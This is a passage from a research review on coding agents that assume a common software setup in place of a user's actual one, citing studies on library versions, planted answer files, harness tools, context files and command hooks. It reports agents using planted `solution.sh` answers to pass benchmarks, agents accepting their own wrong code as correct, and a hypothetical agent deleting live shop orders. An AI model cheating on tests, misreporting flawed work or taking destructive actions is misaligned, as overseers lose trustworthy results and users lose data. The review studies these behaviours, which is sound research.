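This experiment is good evidence that a model can understand an unusual condition and still give the usual answer. It is only indirect evidence about coding agents, because the models had no tools and made no changes that could go wrong. The models all date from early 2025 or before, and they differ too much from one another for us to predict how current models would score.

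### Code for stated library versions

Models may fail on unusual software setups because they don't know them well, rather than because they assume a common one. Ignorance is a less plausible explanation for wrong answers about infertile rabbits. In *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants*, Gu, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave five models 3,011 programming puzzles in each of nine languages, from Python to the rarely used Racket. The models succeeded more often in mainstream languages, and much of their code in the niche ones did not even compile. The prompt specified the language, so the models had no chance to substitute a popular one. When a model can choose, picking a popular language may give the user a better chance of working code.

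Wu and colleagues similarly tested how models handle library versions. A function can disappear, change its name or work differently between versions of a library, so code written for version 4.36.2 of transformers, a library for running AI models, may fail or behave differently with version 4.8.0. A model trained mostly on code for one version may write for that version even when the user has a different one installed.

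Their test, VersiBCB, also starts from BigCodeBench. The researchers took a working solution, moved its libraries to earlier and later versions, and looked for the points where it broke. An AI agent then repaired the code, and people checked the result. This gave 601 combinations of versions across 36 libraries. Each answer runs in an isolated environment with the versions stated in the prompt and counts as correct only if it passes every test.

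In one form of the test, called generation, the model writes the code from a description. In the other, called migration, it gets code that worked with different versions and has to adapt it. The stronger models did far better at migration:

| Model | Generation | Migration |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 27.8% | 53.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23.9% | 66.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 18.5% | 57.2% |

The same DeepSeek model scored 88.4% on HumanEval+, a popular test with no version requirements. Wu and colleagues take the gap as a sign that version requirements make coding much harder. They are probably right, but HumanEval+ contains different tasks, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from the version requirements.

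It is also unclear how many failures were substitution. By a preliminary count, GPT-4.1-mini's failure rate was about 40% higher on versions released after its training data ended, which looks more like missing knowledge than substitution. The use of deprecated functions, which still work but which a library's makers tell people to stop using, is a clearer sign that models default to older code. On tasks chosen to test this, the small model Llama 3.1 8B passed 30.5% when the researchers accepted deprecated functions and 22.0% when they did not.

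Wu and colleagues tried three ways to help that small model. Retrieval adds documentation and examples for the stated versions to the prompt. A mixture of experts attaches small trained modules, each specialised in certain versions, and selects which ones to use for each request. Memory loads saved internal data from earlier work on version-specific code.

Retrieval, experts and memory each helped little with generation. The model passed 49 of 335 tasks unaided, 51 with retrieval, 50 with experts and 51 with memory. Experts raised the average share of tests that each answer passed from 33% to 39%, so some programs came closer to working. Memory helped more on migration, where the model passed 142 of 334 tasks unaided, 147 with retrieval, 145 with experts and 161 with memory. Memory still helped when the researchers changed the versions again. The model then passed 98 of 215 migration tasks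 with memory and 78 unaided.

The failures show that a remedy can introduce its own wrong assumptions, and that a model given more information about versions may still use the wrong part of it. In one task, the expert system had to write for version 1.12.0 of a library but picked the module trained on version 1.1.3, and the resulting code didn't work. In another, the model needed two different statistics, but retrieved examples led it to calculate the same one twice.

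### What newer models do when a project supplies examples

In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured the defaults of newer models and then showed them evidence against those defaults. Four agents, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol, each had to add a feature to a small web service for managing tasks. Six details of the code each had two workable options, such as returning a task's ID as a number or as text.

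The researchers first removed all the existing features so that the agents had no examples to copy. All four agents had the same default for each of the six details, and they preferred numbers for identifiers. The researchers then restored the features in the opposite style, and the agents followed the existing code in 359 of 360 trials.

That contrasts sharply with Gemini's rewrite of the speech program and shows that a model's default may reveal little about its behaviour in an established project. Twist and colleagues cite early evidence, from *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025), that agents use a wider range of libraries in real projects.

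The harness may also contribute. Twist and colleagues sent their prompts without the standing instructions that a harness normally adds. Claude Code's instructions, as Ong quotes them, tell the model to follow a project's existing patterns and never to "assume that a given library is available, even if it is well known". An empty project has no patterns to follow, so the model falls back on its defaults.

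However, Zhu and colleagues made the existing style easy to follow by telling the agents to follow the conventions of the existing code and putting the examples in files closely related to the one they had to write. The location of the examples mattered a great deal. The agents adopted the less usual style 96% of the time when three files for the same part of the service used it, but 4% of the time when it appeared only in three files for a neighbouring part. In some trials, moving a single example from one file to another changed the rate from 0% to 100%.

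The agents had good reason to copy the nearest files when the two parts disagreed. But facts about a machine are often recorded far from the code an agent is editing. For example, the shop's keys are in a folder outside the project, and that location is recorded only in an environment variable.

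## Experiments with agents working in an environment

An agent on the shop's machine might print the environment variables for some other reason and see, among dozens of lines, where the keys are, but still not use that information. Engländer and colleagues designed their experiment to measure seeing and using separately, with planted solutions, a method they call solution injection. They reasoned that an agent that ignores a file labelled as the answer is unlikely to act on subtler information in a real environment.

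### Planted solutions

The researchers adapted three existing tests. Terminal-Bench contains varied command-line tasks, SWE-Bench Verified contains reported bugs in real software projects for agents to fix, and AppWorld simulates everyday apps. In Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Verified, the researchers put a complete solution in the agent's working folder as a file named `solution.sh`. In AppWorld, they added a command that prints the solution and described what the command does in the help text that lists the available commands.

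Each model attempted every task ten times. An attempt counts as a discovery if the output of any command shows the solution file or command, and as an interaction if the agent then issues a command that mentions it. A discovery therefore means only that the text reached the model, which may have ignored it.

The researchers also wanted to know how often at least one of several attempts would use the solution. If *c* out of *n* attempts used it, the chance that a random selection of *k* attempts includes at least one of them is

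1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. Suppose an agent opens the file in three of its ten attempts at a task. For a single attempt the formula gives 30%, and for five attempts it gives 1 − 21/252, or about 92%. The reported rates average this over all tasks. The table shows the rates for single attempts.

| Test | gpt-oss-120b (saw / used) | GLM-4.7 (saw / used) | Fine-tuned Command A Reasoning (saw / used) |
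|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 81% / 37% | 79% / 50% | 80% / 50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 98% / 17% | 53% / 6% | 94% / 15% |
| AppWorld | 98% / 0.5% | 100% / 0.3% | 91% / 6% |

Over ten attempts per task, gpt-oss-120b used the solution at least once on 82.5% of Terminal-Bench tasks but only 5% of AppWorld tasks. On Terminal-Bench, it often missed the file on one attempt and opened it on another, while on AppWorld it missed the solution almost every time.

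The planted answers helped when agents used them. They raised gpt-oss-120b's success rate on Terminal-Bench from 44.5% to 55.9%, but added only 2.6 percentage points on AppWorld and 1.0 on SWE-Bench Verified.

### What made agents use more of what they saw

The Terminal-Bench figures come from agents that were told to look around. With the researchers' basic prompt, gpt-oss-120b used the planted solution in 23% of attempts. Asking it to explore the environment before starting raised this to 29%, and adding general advice to be curious or to reflect after each step raised it to about 30%. Only an explicit instruction to investigate every file it discovered produced the 37% in the table. That instruction also gave the best results on the original tasks, which had no planted solutions, raising success from 40.0% to 44.5%. Inspecting the environment therefore seems useful in general, not only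 for finding planted answers.

More reasoning also helped on Terminal-Bench. In attempts where the solution appeared, gpt-oss-120b used it 18% of the time at low reasoning effort, 37% at medium and 46% at high. On AppWorld, use stayed at or near zero at every setting. Long reasoning often had the opposite effect in the altered puzzles of Jang and colleagues, making models worse at respecting an unusual condition, but those puzzles stated the condition in the question, so the models didn't have to discover it. Extra reasoning may make an agent more likely to notice a surprising fact but also give it more opportunity to explain the fact away.

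The tools in the harness also affected how often agents used a solution they had seen. Engländer and colleagues ran two models on SWE-Bench Verified with only bash, the Linux command line, and then added a dedicated tool for editing files. In every combination of model and harness, the editing tool raised the success rate and made agents less likely to use the solution. In the SWE-agent harness, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 16.0% of attempts with bash alone and 8.4% with the editing tool. According to the paper's summary, restricting agents to bash roughly doubles the rate, but that holds only in SWE-agent. In the other harness, Terminus, adding the editing tool lowered the rate from 17.4% to 11.3% for gpt-oss-120b and from 21.5% to 19.0% for a fine-tuned Command A Reasoning.

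Agents without an editing tool may struggle more and so look harder for help, but this doesn't seem to fully explain why they use the solution more often. It is plausible in SWE-agent, where gpt-oss-120b solved only 5.8% of the original tasks with bash alone and 50.8% with the editing tool. In Terminus, though, the model coped well with bash, and the editing tool still cut its use of the solution by about a third. Agents that opened the solution also tended to do so early, around the 15th step without the tool and the 18th with it, before most of the struggling would have happened. Engländer and colleagues conjecture that an agent with a dedicated tool uses it straight away instead of examining its surroundings first.

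Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Is in the Interface*, support the point that a tool's form changes behaviour even when it adds no new ability. They gave three models six sets of tools that could all do roughly the same things, and collected 11,700 runs. Success rates stayed similar, but when agents could search a project by describing what they wanted in plain English, they reached over 11% more of the relevant files, even though the search ran on ordinary bash commands. A tool for recording hypotheses and marking them confirmed or refuted had little effect, which suggests that giving agents a place to record their assumptions doesn't make them question those assumptions.

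Engländer and colleagues trained one version of Command A Reasoning on varied command-line tasks and another only on AppWorld tasks. On AppWorld, the narrowly trained version solved more tasks at the first attempt (44.2% against 34.5%) but used planted solutions less often (3.7% against 6.3%). Over ten attempts, the broadly trained version solved more tasks (69.0% against 65.8%), which suggests that narrow training had left the model with fewer approaches to try.

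A version trained only on software repair, however, used planted solutions on SWE-Bench Verified more often than the broadly trained version (21.5% against 14.8%). Each version was trained only once. Because these figures compare only fine-tuned models, they can show that one kind of training is worse than another, but not that fine-tuning made a curious model incurious.

### Whether the agents were avoiding a cheat

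To find out whether agents were deliberately avoiding the planted solutions, Engländer and colleagues had GLM-4.7 read what each agent wrote in the three turns after it saw the solution and sort the response into one of five categories. No agent rejected the solution as a possible trap. Agents said they preferred their own approach in at most 4.9% of cases, depending on the model and test. The researchers checked 50 of these classifications by hand and found the quoted evidence correct each time.

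None of the five categories covers an agent that considers using the solution cheating. An agent that wrote such an objection would presumably have fallen into one of the two categories for deliberate rejection, so written objections must have been rare. Silent objections are harder to rule out, because developers may have trained a model to leave answer keys alone, and it could do so without comment.

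Other tests make this explanation less likely. When the researchers named the planted file `README.md`, the usual name for a project's introductory notes, gpt-oss-120b used it in 37.5% of Terminal-Bench attempts, almost exactly as often as `solution.sh`, even though reading a README isn't cheating. The result is also worrying because an owner would be likely to explain an unusual setup in a README, and the model had seen the file's name in 82% of attempts.

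In another test, the harness interrupted the agent when the solution first appeared, with a message asking it to consider whether anything it had observed could be relevant. Use of the solution rose from 37% to 53%. The message didn't mention the solution or give permission to use it, though an agent might have taken it as a hint. When the task included an instruction to find the file and run it, the rate reached 95%, but that instruction would have both drawn attention to the file and removed any doubt about whether using it was cheating.

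Inattention is therefore the best explanation for most of these runs, though the degree varied. On SWE-Bench Verified, over 96% of the agents that didn't use a solution never mentioned it. The paper's discussion describes all the ignored solutions as unmentioned, but its own counts show that gpt-oss-120b mentioned the solution in half of the Terminal-Bench cases. A mention could be very slight, as in one AppWorld example where the agent copied out a list of available apps that included "solution", then looked up the phone app.

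However, ignoring optional help differs from misreading a user's setup. Agents could substitute a common setup more often than these figures suggest, since setups are seldom labeled as important, or less often, since a wrong assumption often causes an error message that is harder to ignore.

### Tools that are no longer there

A closer test is to remove something the model assumes is there. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a harness whose parts they could change one at a time. The full version offers tools such as `read_file`, `edit_file` and `grep_text`. In the reduced version, the agent can read, search and edit only through bash, which can do all three. The table gives success rates for four models with each version.

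| Model | SWE-Bench Verified (full tools / bash only) | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (full tools / bash only) |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% / 10.2% | 13.5% / 3.4% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% / 42.4% | 28.1% / 23.6% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% / 69.4% | 44.9% / 50.6% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 68.6% / 45.4% | 37.1% / 43.8% |

The smallest model, Nemotron-3 30B, kept calling tools that did not exist. On Terminal-Bench, 66% of its bash-only runs ended after such calls, and the average run fell from 71 turns to 15. Fan and colleagues conclude that the model fell back on patterns from its training instead of using bash commands to do the same things. They didn't train a second version to confirm this, but Thangarajah and colleagues similarly found that fine-tuned models lose much of their skill outside the harness used to train them.

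Of the experiments with working agents described so far, this one comes closest to measuring substitution directly. The model acted as though common tools were available when they weren't, often enough to ruin most of its runs. The experiment still differs from the shop in that the missing tools belonged to the harness rather than a user's machine, and the mistake stopped the agent instead of letting it carry on and do damage.

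The largest Nemotron model had no such trouble. With bash alone it solved significantly more of the SWE-Bench tasks at about half the cost, apparently because it could combine several operations in one command. (Its gain on Terminal-Bench amounts to five tasks out of 89, which could be luck.)

Model size doesn't fully explain the losses, since Mistral Medium 3.5 lost 23 points on SWE-Bench Verified when it had only bash. A third of those runs ended without a single edit, compared with 1.2% when it had the full set of tools. It lost nothing on Terminal-Bench, where it already did most of its work through bash. A model may therefore adapt in one kind of work but not in another. Some of the SWE-Bench loss may also come from losing the automatic error checks that the full tools run on each edit.

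The same study found another way an agent can lose track of a fact. Long sessions exceed the amount of text a model can take in, so harnesses shorten or remove old command output. Fan and colleagues gave their agents a tool for retrieving what the harness had removed. No agent called it in 36 of the 64 settings that included it. Having the tool did not improve success. This isn't necessarily a fault, because agents can often rerun a command instead. But if the harness removed the detailed listing of the shop's test folder before the deletion, the agent would probably not look it up again.

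### Unchecked assumptions in failed runs

Researchers can also collect failures and count how many came from an unchecked assumption, instead of creating the surprise on purpose as these experiments do. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) gathered 3,132 runs by GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet on increasingly long tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots, to see where the agents failed. A language model then sorted the 1,995 failures into seven categories, and it agreed closely with a human expert on a sample of 40.

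One category, false assumption, covers agents that treat a general pattern as universal without checking. The examples include an agent that assumes every database table has a `created_at` column, and one that assumes certain files belong to the user without looking up their owner. This category is very close to substitution but somewhat broader, because it also includes made-up personal details and failures of long reasoning.

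False assumptions accounted for few failures. On websites, the judge attributed 5.4% of Claude's failures and 1.4% of GPT-5-mini's to them. On databases, where only GPT-5-mini's runs were available, the share was 7.5%. For operating systems, the setting most like a user's machine, subtracting the other categories leaves about 5% for false assumptions and forgotten instructions combined. Planning errors were far more common, accounting for 37% of failures on operating systems and around three-quarters or more in each of the other settings.

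These percentages probably understate the problem. Wang and colleagues built their website and operating system tasks from ones that GPT-5-mini had solved every time in a trial run. This would have excluded any task that the model failed because the setup contradicted what it expected.

The count also depends on how failures are categorized. When an agent doesn't recheck a database and writes a query using column names that have since changed, the failure counts under "environment". That category holds 44% of Claude's operating system failures, including runs where a command failed and the agent carried on as if it had worked. Counting every unverified belief about the system would give a larger total, but the published figures don't allow an estimate of how much larger.

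Agents also make mistaken assumptions about their own earlier work. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten agents 280 chains of 20 programming requests, drawn from the histories of 140 open-source projects. Each request began a new conversation, but the agent continued from the code it had left after the previous request. Hidden tests checked the code after each request, but the agent never saw the results. The agents completed 95% of individual requests but only 51% of the chains.

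The size of that drop is not in itself evidence of false beliefs. An agent that succeeds at each request 95% of the time, independently, would get through all 20 without a slip only 36% of the time, and the agents in fact managed 39%. (The higher figure of 51% includes chains where the agent had repaired its mistakes by the end.)

Better evidence comes from cases where an agent made a mistake that nobody pointed out. Agents failed the next request 9 to 19 percentage points more often than when they attempted the same request on the original developers' code. They did almost as well on their own code as on human code when their code had passed the hidden tests, so the difficulty came from treating broken code as sound.

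These false beliefs were about the agent's own code, and the user's setup was ordinary, but the study shows how badly agents detect errors that cause no visible failure. The agents relied on tests they had written themselves, which barely reduced the chance of a mistake. When Cuadron and Gupta asked the models to review finished code, the Claude models and several others accepted 77 to 95% of the wrong programs, while the OpenAI models rejected 41 to 58% of the correct ones. An agent that installs a library with the wrong package manager will also see its tests pass, and there is little reason to expect it to discover the mistake by reviewing its own work.

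Telling agents once, without further detail, that verification had failed raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. Agents can evidently fix some of their mistakes once they know to look for them.

### Agents that do adapt

Some evidence suggests, however, that agents can adapt to an unusual setup. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, asked six agents to solve 80 short problems in each of four deliberately strange languages, including Brainfuck and Whitespace. Brainfuck programs are written with only eight different punctuation marks, which move a pointer and change numbers in memory, and Whitespace programs use only spaces, tabs and line breaks. The agents could run their code any number of times, and had three chances per problem to pass hidden tests.

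GPT-5.4 at its highest effort setting solved 99.7% of the problems and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%. GPT-5.4 mini solved only 32.5%, Claude Haiku 4.5 24.7% and Kimi K2.5 11.3%. On SWE-Bench Verified, which uses ordinary Python projects, the same six agents score within seven points of one another, so it reveals little of this difference.

The strongest agents succeeded by using a familiar language to generate code in the unfamiliar one. On one Brainfuck task, Opus 4.6 first wrote the program by hand and failed. It then wrote a Python program to generate the Brainfuck code, which was 13 times as long as the first attempt and passed every test. When the researchers banned this method, Opus solved 27 Brainfuck problems instead of 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29 instead of 79.

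The agents still relied on what they knew best, but they handed in work in the language the user had asked for, so this was not substitution. An agent in the shop could similarly plan its work in npm terms and translate each step into the matching pnpm command.

Weaker agents needed more than a description of the strategy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems both before and after Sharma and colleagues described the strategy to it in writing. When they gave it working helper code, it solved 64. Haiku 4.5 stayed near the bottom even with the code.

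This is good evidence that strong agents can learn an unfamiliar tool while they work, but much weaker evidence that they would notice one on their own. The instructions named the language, and a program written in any other language would have failed at once. But the owner of an unusual machine may never mention what is unusual about it, and the usual command may run there without an error.

In ordinary coding work, agents also inspect the project more when they have more time to think. In *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, Badertdinov and Golubev (2026) used a program that recognises searching, reading, editing and testing to sort the actions in 143,209 runs. Raising Claude Opus 4.8 from its lowest effort setting to a very high one in Claude Code increased its average run from 31 actions to 54. About 13 of the additional actions were exploration and reading.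 The share of runs in which it checked the state of the project after its last edit rose from 12.7% to 66.8%.

The checks in that last figure are commands such as `git status` and `git diff`, which list what has changed in a project. In the shop, they would probably reveal the stray `package-lock.json`. They would not reveal the deleted orders, which are outside the project folder, and a check made after the last edit would be too late to save them anyway. The share of actions spent reading files rose only from 23% to 25%, so the agent did more of everything but did not divide its effort noticeably more cautiously. Badertdinov and Golubev recorded only what the agents did, and their data don't show whether an agent acted on what it read.

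### Whether newer models do it less

None of these studies measured substitution across successive generations of models, so any change between generations has to be inferred from indirect comparisons. The experiments with planted solutions tested models that are now well behind the frontier, and the low rates at which those models used the solutions may not hold for current ones. The largest Nemotron model avoided the smallest one's failure with missing tools, but both belong to the same generation, so this shows an effect of size. Similarly, GPT-5.4 is stronger than its mini version but no newer.

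Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, completed 39% of the chains of requests, Opus 5 (July) completed 62%, and Opus 5.5 (September) completed 67%. The share of newly failing tests that the models repaired at the next request without any message also rose, from 22% to 26% to 30%. But Opus 5.5 still left 70% of these failures in place when it moved on, and all three models accepted most of the wrong programs they reviewed.

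Newer models don't consistently inspect their environment more than older ones. Badertdinov and Golubev compared releases at matching effort settings in a single harness. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 took 24 actions per run and the later GPT-5.6 Sol took 13, though the proportion spent reading was nearly the same. Claude Opus took 47 actions in version 4.6, 33 in version 4.8 and 48 in Opus 5. Fewer actions can mean better-chosen ones, and a single command can do several things, so these counts don't prove that GPT-5.6 Sol is careless. But they make it hard to argue that agents are becoming safer on unusual machines because they inspect more.

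Newer and stronger models probably substitute the common setup for the user's own less often when something prompts them to adapt, such as an error message, an explicit instruction (which a context file can provide), or examples of existing code, which the agents of Zhu and colleagues almost always followed. There is no comparable evidence of progress in cases where the usual command appears to work, as it did when the shop's agent emptied the linked folder. Measuring progress there would require giving several generations of agents the same task on pairs of machines that differ in one detail that is easy to miss, much as some researchers have altered known security challenges.

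## Tests of ways to make agents follow the actual setup

A user with an unusual setup can describe it in a context file, make the wrong command fail, or have the agent inspect the environment or ask before it acts. Researchers have tested context files far more than the other methods, and many developers already use them to describe their setups. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) classified a sample of 332 context files and found that 63.0% contained commands for building or running the project and 38.9% covered its configuration or environment. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 72.6% of repositories with agent instructions had at least one rule on building, environment or delivery.

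### Context files and completed tasks

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues at ETH Zurich tested whether context files help agents finish real work in *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026). They drew 138 tasks from 12 Python projects whose developers had written a context file. Each task was based on a change the developers had made, and tests checked the agent's version of it. Four agents attempted every task three times, once with no context file, once with the developers' file, and once with a file the agent had generated. The table shows the share of tasks each agent solved.

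| Model | No file | Developers' file | Generated file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 70.3% | 65.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 55.8% | 50.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 53.6% | 47.1% |

The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 percentage points on average, or 13 more successes in 552 attempts. The weakest model, Qwen3, accounts for 11 of those 13. If the files had no effect, chance would still produce a difference this large about 21% of the time (p = 0.21), so the gain isn't statistically significant. The files also raised the agents' costs. The paper's text gives the increase as at most 19%, but in its cost table 19% is the average, and GPT-5.2's cost rose by about 42%.

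The agents did seem to follow the files, however. They used uv, a newer Python package manager, 1.6 times per task when the context file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. This is weaker evidence than it looks that one line in a context file can change which package manager an agent uses, because Gloaguen and colleagues only divided the runs by whether the file named the tool. Their appendix reports no attempt to match similar projects. A project whose context file mentions uv probably also has a uv lockfile and a README full of uv commands, so agents might have used uv there anyway.

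The containers for the 138 tasks had uv installed, so agents that didn't use it could have. On the same tasks, agents used uv and other project-specific tools more often with a context file than without one. The files therefore had an effect, but probably a smaller one than the difference between 1.6 and 0.01. Those figures count only uses of uv, so they don't show how often an agent ran the wrong package manager.

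Agents can follow instructions more closely without solving more tasks because the tests check only the finished code. An agent that added a library with the wrong tool or left a stray lockfile could still pass every test.

Much of the information in the files was also available elsewhere. When the researchers deleted the projects' other documentation, generated context files raised success by 2.7% on average. Descriptions of the project's layout didn't help agents reach the relevant code faster, and GPT-5.1 mini used commands to find and reread a context file that the harness had already given it. Agents with a context file also did extra work to follow its instructions, running more tests and reading more files. Gloaguen and colleagues add that models may have already learned Python's tools well, in which case a file would help less than it would with a rarer setup.

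*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) also found that context files had no measurable effect on success. Claude Code attempted 15 tasks from three Python projects and Codex attempted 17, with three attempts per task in each condition. Claude Code succeeded 53.3% of the time without a context file and 55.6% with one, while Codex succeeded 58.8% of the time without one and 56.9% with one. The study was so small that it had only a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point improvement. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a null result from an underpowered study does not prove that something is useless.

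Khatri examined the failures and found that in the attempts that came closest to passing, the agents lacked skill rather than information about the project's setup. For example, one task required a program to refresh its login token before the token expired, but the agent wrote code that waited for a rejection and then tried again.

In one project, though, a fact about the setup did seem to change how an agent worked. The context file for opshin, a compiler, includes a warning that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full set an average of 3.67 times per attempt without the file and 2.44 times with it. The average fell to 1.67 when Khatri instead put the same information in a separate file for the agent to open. Attempts with the information were about 24% shorter, a benefit that success rates don't measure. However, Khatri noticed this pattern only after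 the experiment, in a handful of tasks, and Codex took just as long either way.

Context files may even save money overall. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) reports that agents with such a file finished 28.6% sooner at the median and produced 16.6% less text. Nobody has explained why the ETH Zurich result was the opposite. The effect may depend on whether a file saves the agent work, as the opshin warning did, or adds to it.

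### How reliably agents obey a line

Measured rates at which agents follow context files range from almost zero to almost 100%. In an experiment by Zhu and colleagues, agents followed a rule about the format of a web service's responses, and passed the tests, in 117 of 120 runs. The rate looks much lower in records of ordinary work. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) checked 2,053 instructions against changes agents had made in real projects. Agents always followed 54.4% of the instructions and never followed 37.3%. On average, they followed an instruction 59.8% of the time. The rate was 69.9% for instructions about building and running the project and 56.3% for those about configuration and environment.

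These averages are rough. A language model wrote the checking programs, and when one of the researchers inspected 94 of them, only 71.3% tested the instruction correctly. Half the instructions had three or fewer relevant changes to check. Many commands also leave no trace in the finished code, so the method can't show whether an agent ran them. "Use pnpm" is partly an exception, because npm leaves its own lockfile.

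Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, found that a rule's wording can greatly affect how often agents follow it. They added a rule to real context files requiring a marker comment in every function the agent wrote or changed. Claude Sonnet 5 followed the rule in 71.6% of sessions when it was a direct instruction to add the comment, but in only 17.3% when it was an instruction to "never" write a function without one. The difference was smaller for Claude Opus 5, at 78.0% and 70.7%. Two open-weight models followed the rule in less than 21% of sessions whatever the wording.

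The shop's developer might therefore do better to write "use pnpm" than "never use npm". But the researchers tried only one sentence in each style, and they counted a session as following the instruction only if every function had the comment. A comment that seems pointless is also easier to forget than which package manager to use.

The best available experiment doesn't support developers' common worry that an agent will overlook a line in a long file. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) reports 1,650 Claude Code sessions that varied a file's length from 25 to 500 lines, moved a rule around within it, and added a contradictory rule in another file. None of these changes had a detectable effect on whether the agent followed the rule. Dos Santos and colleagues found at least one problem in 91 of 100 popular projects' context files. They flagged 42 files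 for having 200 lines or more, in keeping with Anthropic's advice to stay below that length, but they didn't run any agents.

Within a session, the odds that the agent would include the required comment fell by about 5.6% with each additional function it wrote, although the decline was uneven and depended on the task. An agent that correctly uses pnpm at the start of a long session could therefore stop using it later.

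### When the file is out of date

A context file can also cause a wrong assumption. Of the 100 files that dos Santos and colleagues examined, 24 had never changed since their creation, though work on all those projects had continued. Another 16 contradicted themselves, including one that named two different folders for new components. *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) describes an automatic search that flagged code references as outdated in the context files of 23.0% of 356 repositories. That figure is a rough estimate of how common the problem is, because the search sometimes flags references that are still correct.

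Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, measured the effects of such errors. They took three outdated lines from real projects and had two models fix bugs with each line left as it was, corrected or removed. One line gave the command for running some of a project's tests, which the developers had since moved to another folder. Agents ran the outdated command in 78 of 80 runs.

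The failure was easy to miss because agents often send a command's output through `tail`, which keeps only the last few lines. Linux then normally reports whether `tail` succeeded rather than whether the tests ran. In 19 of Claude Sonnet 5.5's 40 runs with the outdated line, its first check of the repair ran no tests. Agents nearly always recovered and fixed the bug, though Sonnet needed about two extra tool calls. But no agent corrected the context file, so the same error would recur in the next session.

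Xu and Wu, whose agents followed outdated coding conventions, added one sentence to the user's instruction file directing agents to follow the existing code wherever the documentation disagrees with it and to report each conflict. With this sentence, the share of choices that matched the existing code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. Codex stopped rewriting working code, and all 160 runs with the sentence passed their tests.

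Xu and Wu explain the original behaviour by how information reaches the model. The harness presents a context file as an instruction, whereas existing code arrives as tool output. Developers train models to give tool output less authority so that hidden text in a web page can't control them. Lockfiles, folder listings and environment variables also arrive as tool output. If the explanation is right, models give evidence about the machine less weight than a written instruction that conflicts with it, and an owner can correct this by adding a sentence that tells the model to follow the evidence. Nobody has tested the sentence on package managers or file locations, and it can't help when the agent never sees the evidence.

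Another option is to detect outdated files automatically. *Codified Context* (2026) describes a hook that runs when a session starts and warns the agent if code has changed without a matching change to its documentation. At least twice in the project behind the paper, outdated documents led agents to write code that conflicted with recent changes. This evidence comes from one project, without a comparison.

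### Making the wrong command fail

If the shop's developer adds the line "use pnpm to install libraries" to the context file, the agent can learn this without listing the project folder and apply it to commands the developer didn't think of. But it may still sometimes fail to use pnpm. The line also doesn't cover the link from the test data to the live orders, and the developer can't add that link to the file because they have forgotten it exists. The location of the cloud keys is easier to write down, but a compromised agent could then use the file to find them.

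A hook can be an ordinary shell script, according to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, and it doesn't depend on the model's memory. Pocock's *How To Use Claude Code Hooks To Enforce The Right CLI* gives a hook that steers Claude from npm to pnpm. Before the agent runs a command, the harness passes it to the script. If the command begins with `npm`, the script blocks it and returns a message recommending pnpm. According to Pocock, Claude reads the message and tries again with the right command.

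*Solving the Issue of Claude Code Running npm install in pnpm Projects* describes a hook that rewrites the `npm install` command to use ni, a program that finds the project's lockfile and runs the matching package manager. The same hook therefore works in every project without separate instructions for each.

A wrapper works at a lower level. When someone types `npm`, the computer searches a list of folders, called the search path, and runs the first program with that name. An owner can put a small program named `npm` in a folder earlier in the list than the real `npm`, and have it print an error or call pnpm. Khatri used wrappers like this to stop agents from committing or publishing code with git during the experiment.

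The table shows how these three methods would handle some commands in the shop, judging by the published scripts and how wrappers work. (`npx` comes with npm and runs tools from libraries.)

| Command | Pocock's hook | Rewriting hook | Wrapper named `npm` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `npm install dayjs` | blocked | rewritten for pnpm | caught |
| `cd shop && npm install dayjs` | missed | missed | caught |
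| `npx vitest` | missed | rewritten for pnpm | missed |
| a setup script that runs npm | missed | missed | caught |
| `rm -rf tests/data/*` | missed | missed | missed |

Both hooks miss the second command because they check only the start of the line. A wrapper catches it, but only if the agent's shell uses the altered search path and the agent doesn't call the real program by its full path.

Rewriting commands also causes problems. The published script automatically approves the whole line, so when the agent chains an install to another command, the second command also skips the usual permission prompt. If an earlier mistake has left both npm's and pnpm's lockfiles in the folder, ni may choose the wrong package manager. And because the agent doesn't see the correction, it may keep assuming that the project uses npm and write npm commands into the project's README. If the command were blocked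 instead, the agent could tell that its assumption was wrong.

Hooks can also fail without anyone noticing. Programs return a number when they finish, and by convention 1 means failure, but a Claude Code hook normally has to return 2 to block a command. *Claude Code Hooks Explained* warns that a hook returning 1 blocks nothing, so an owner should try the forbidden command before relying on the hook.

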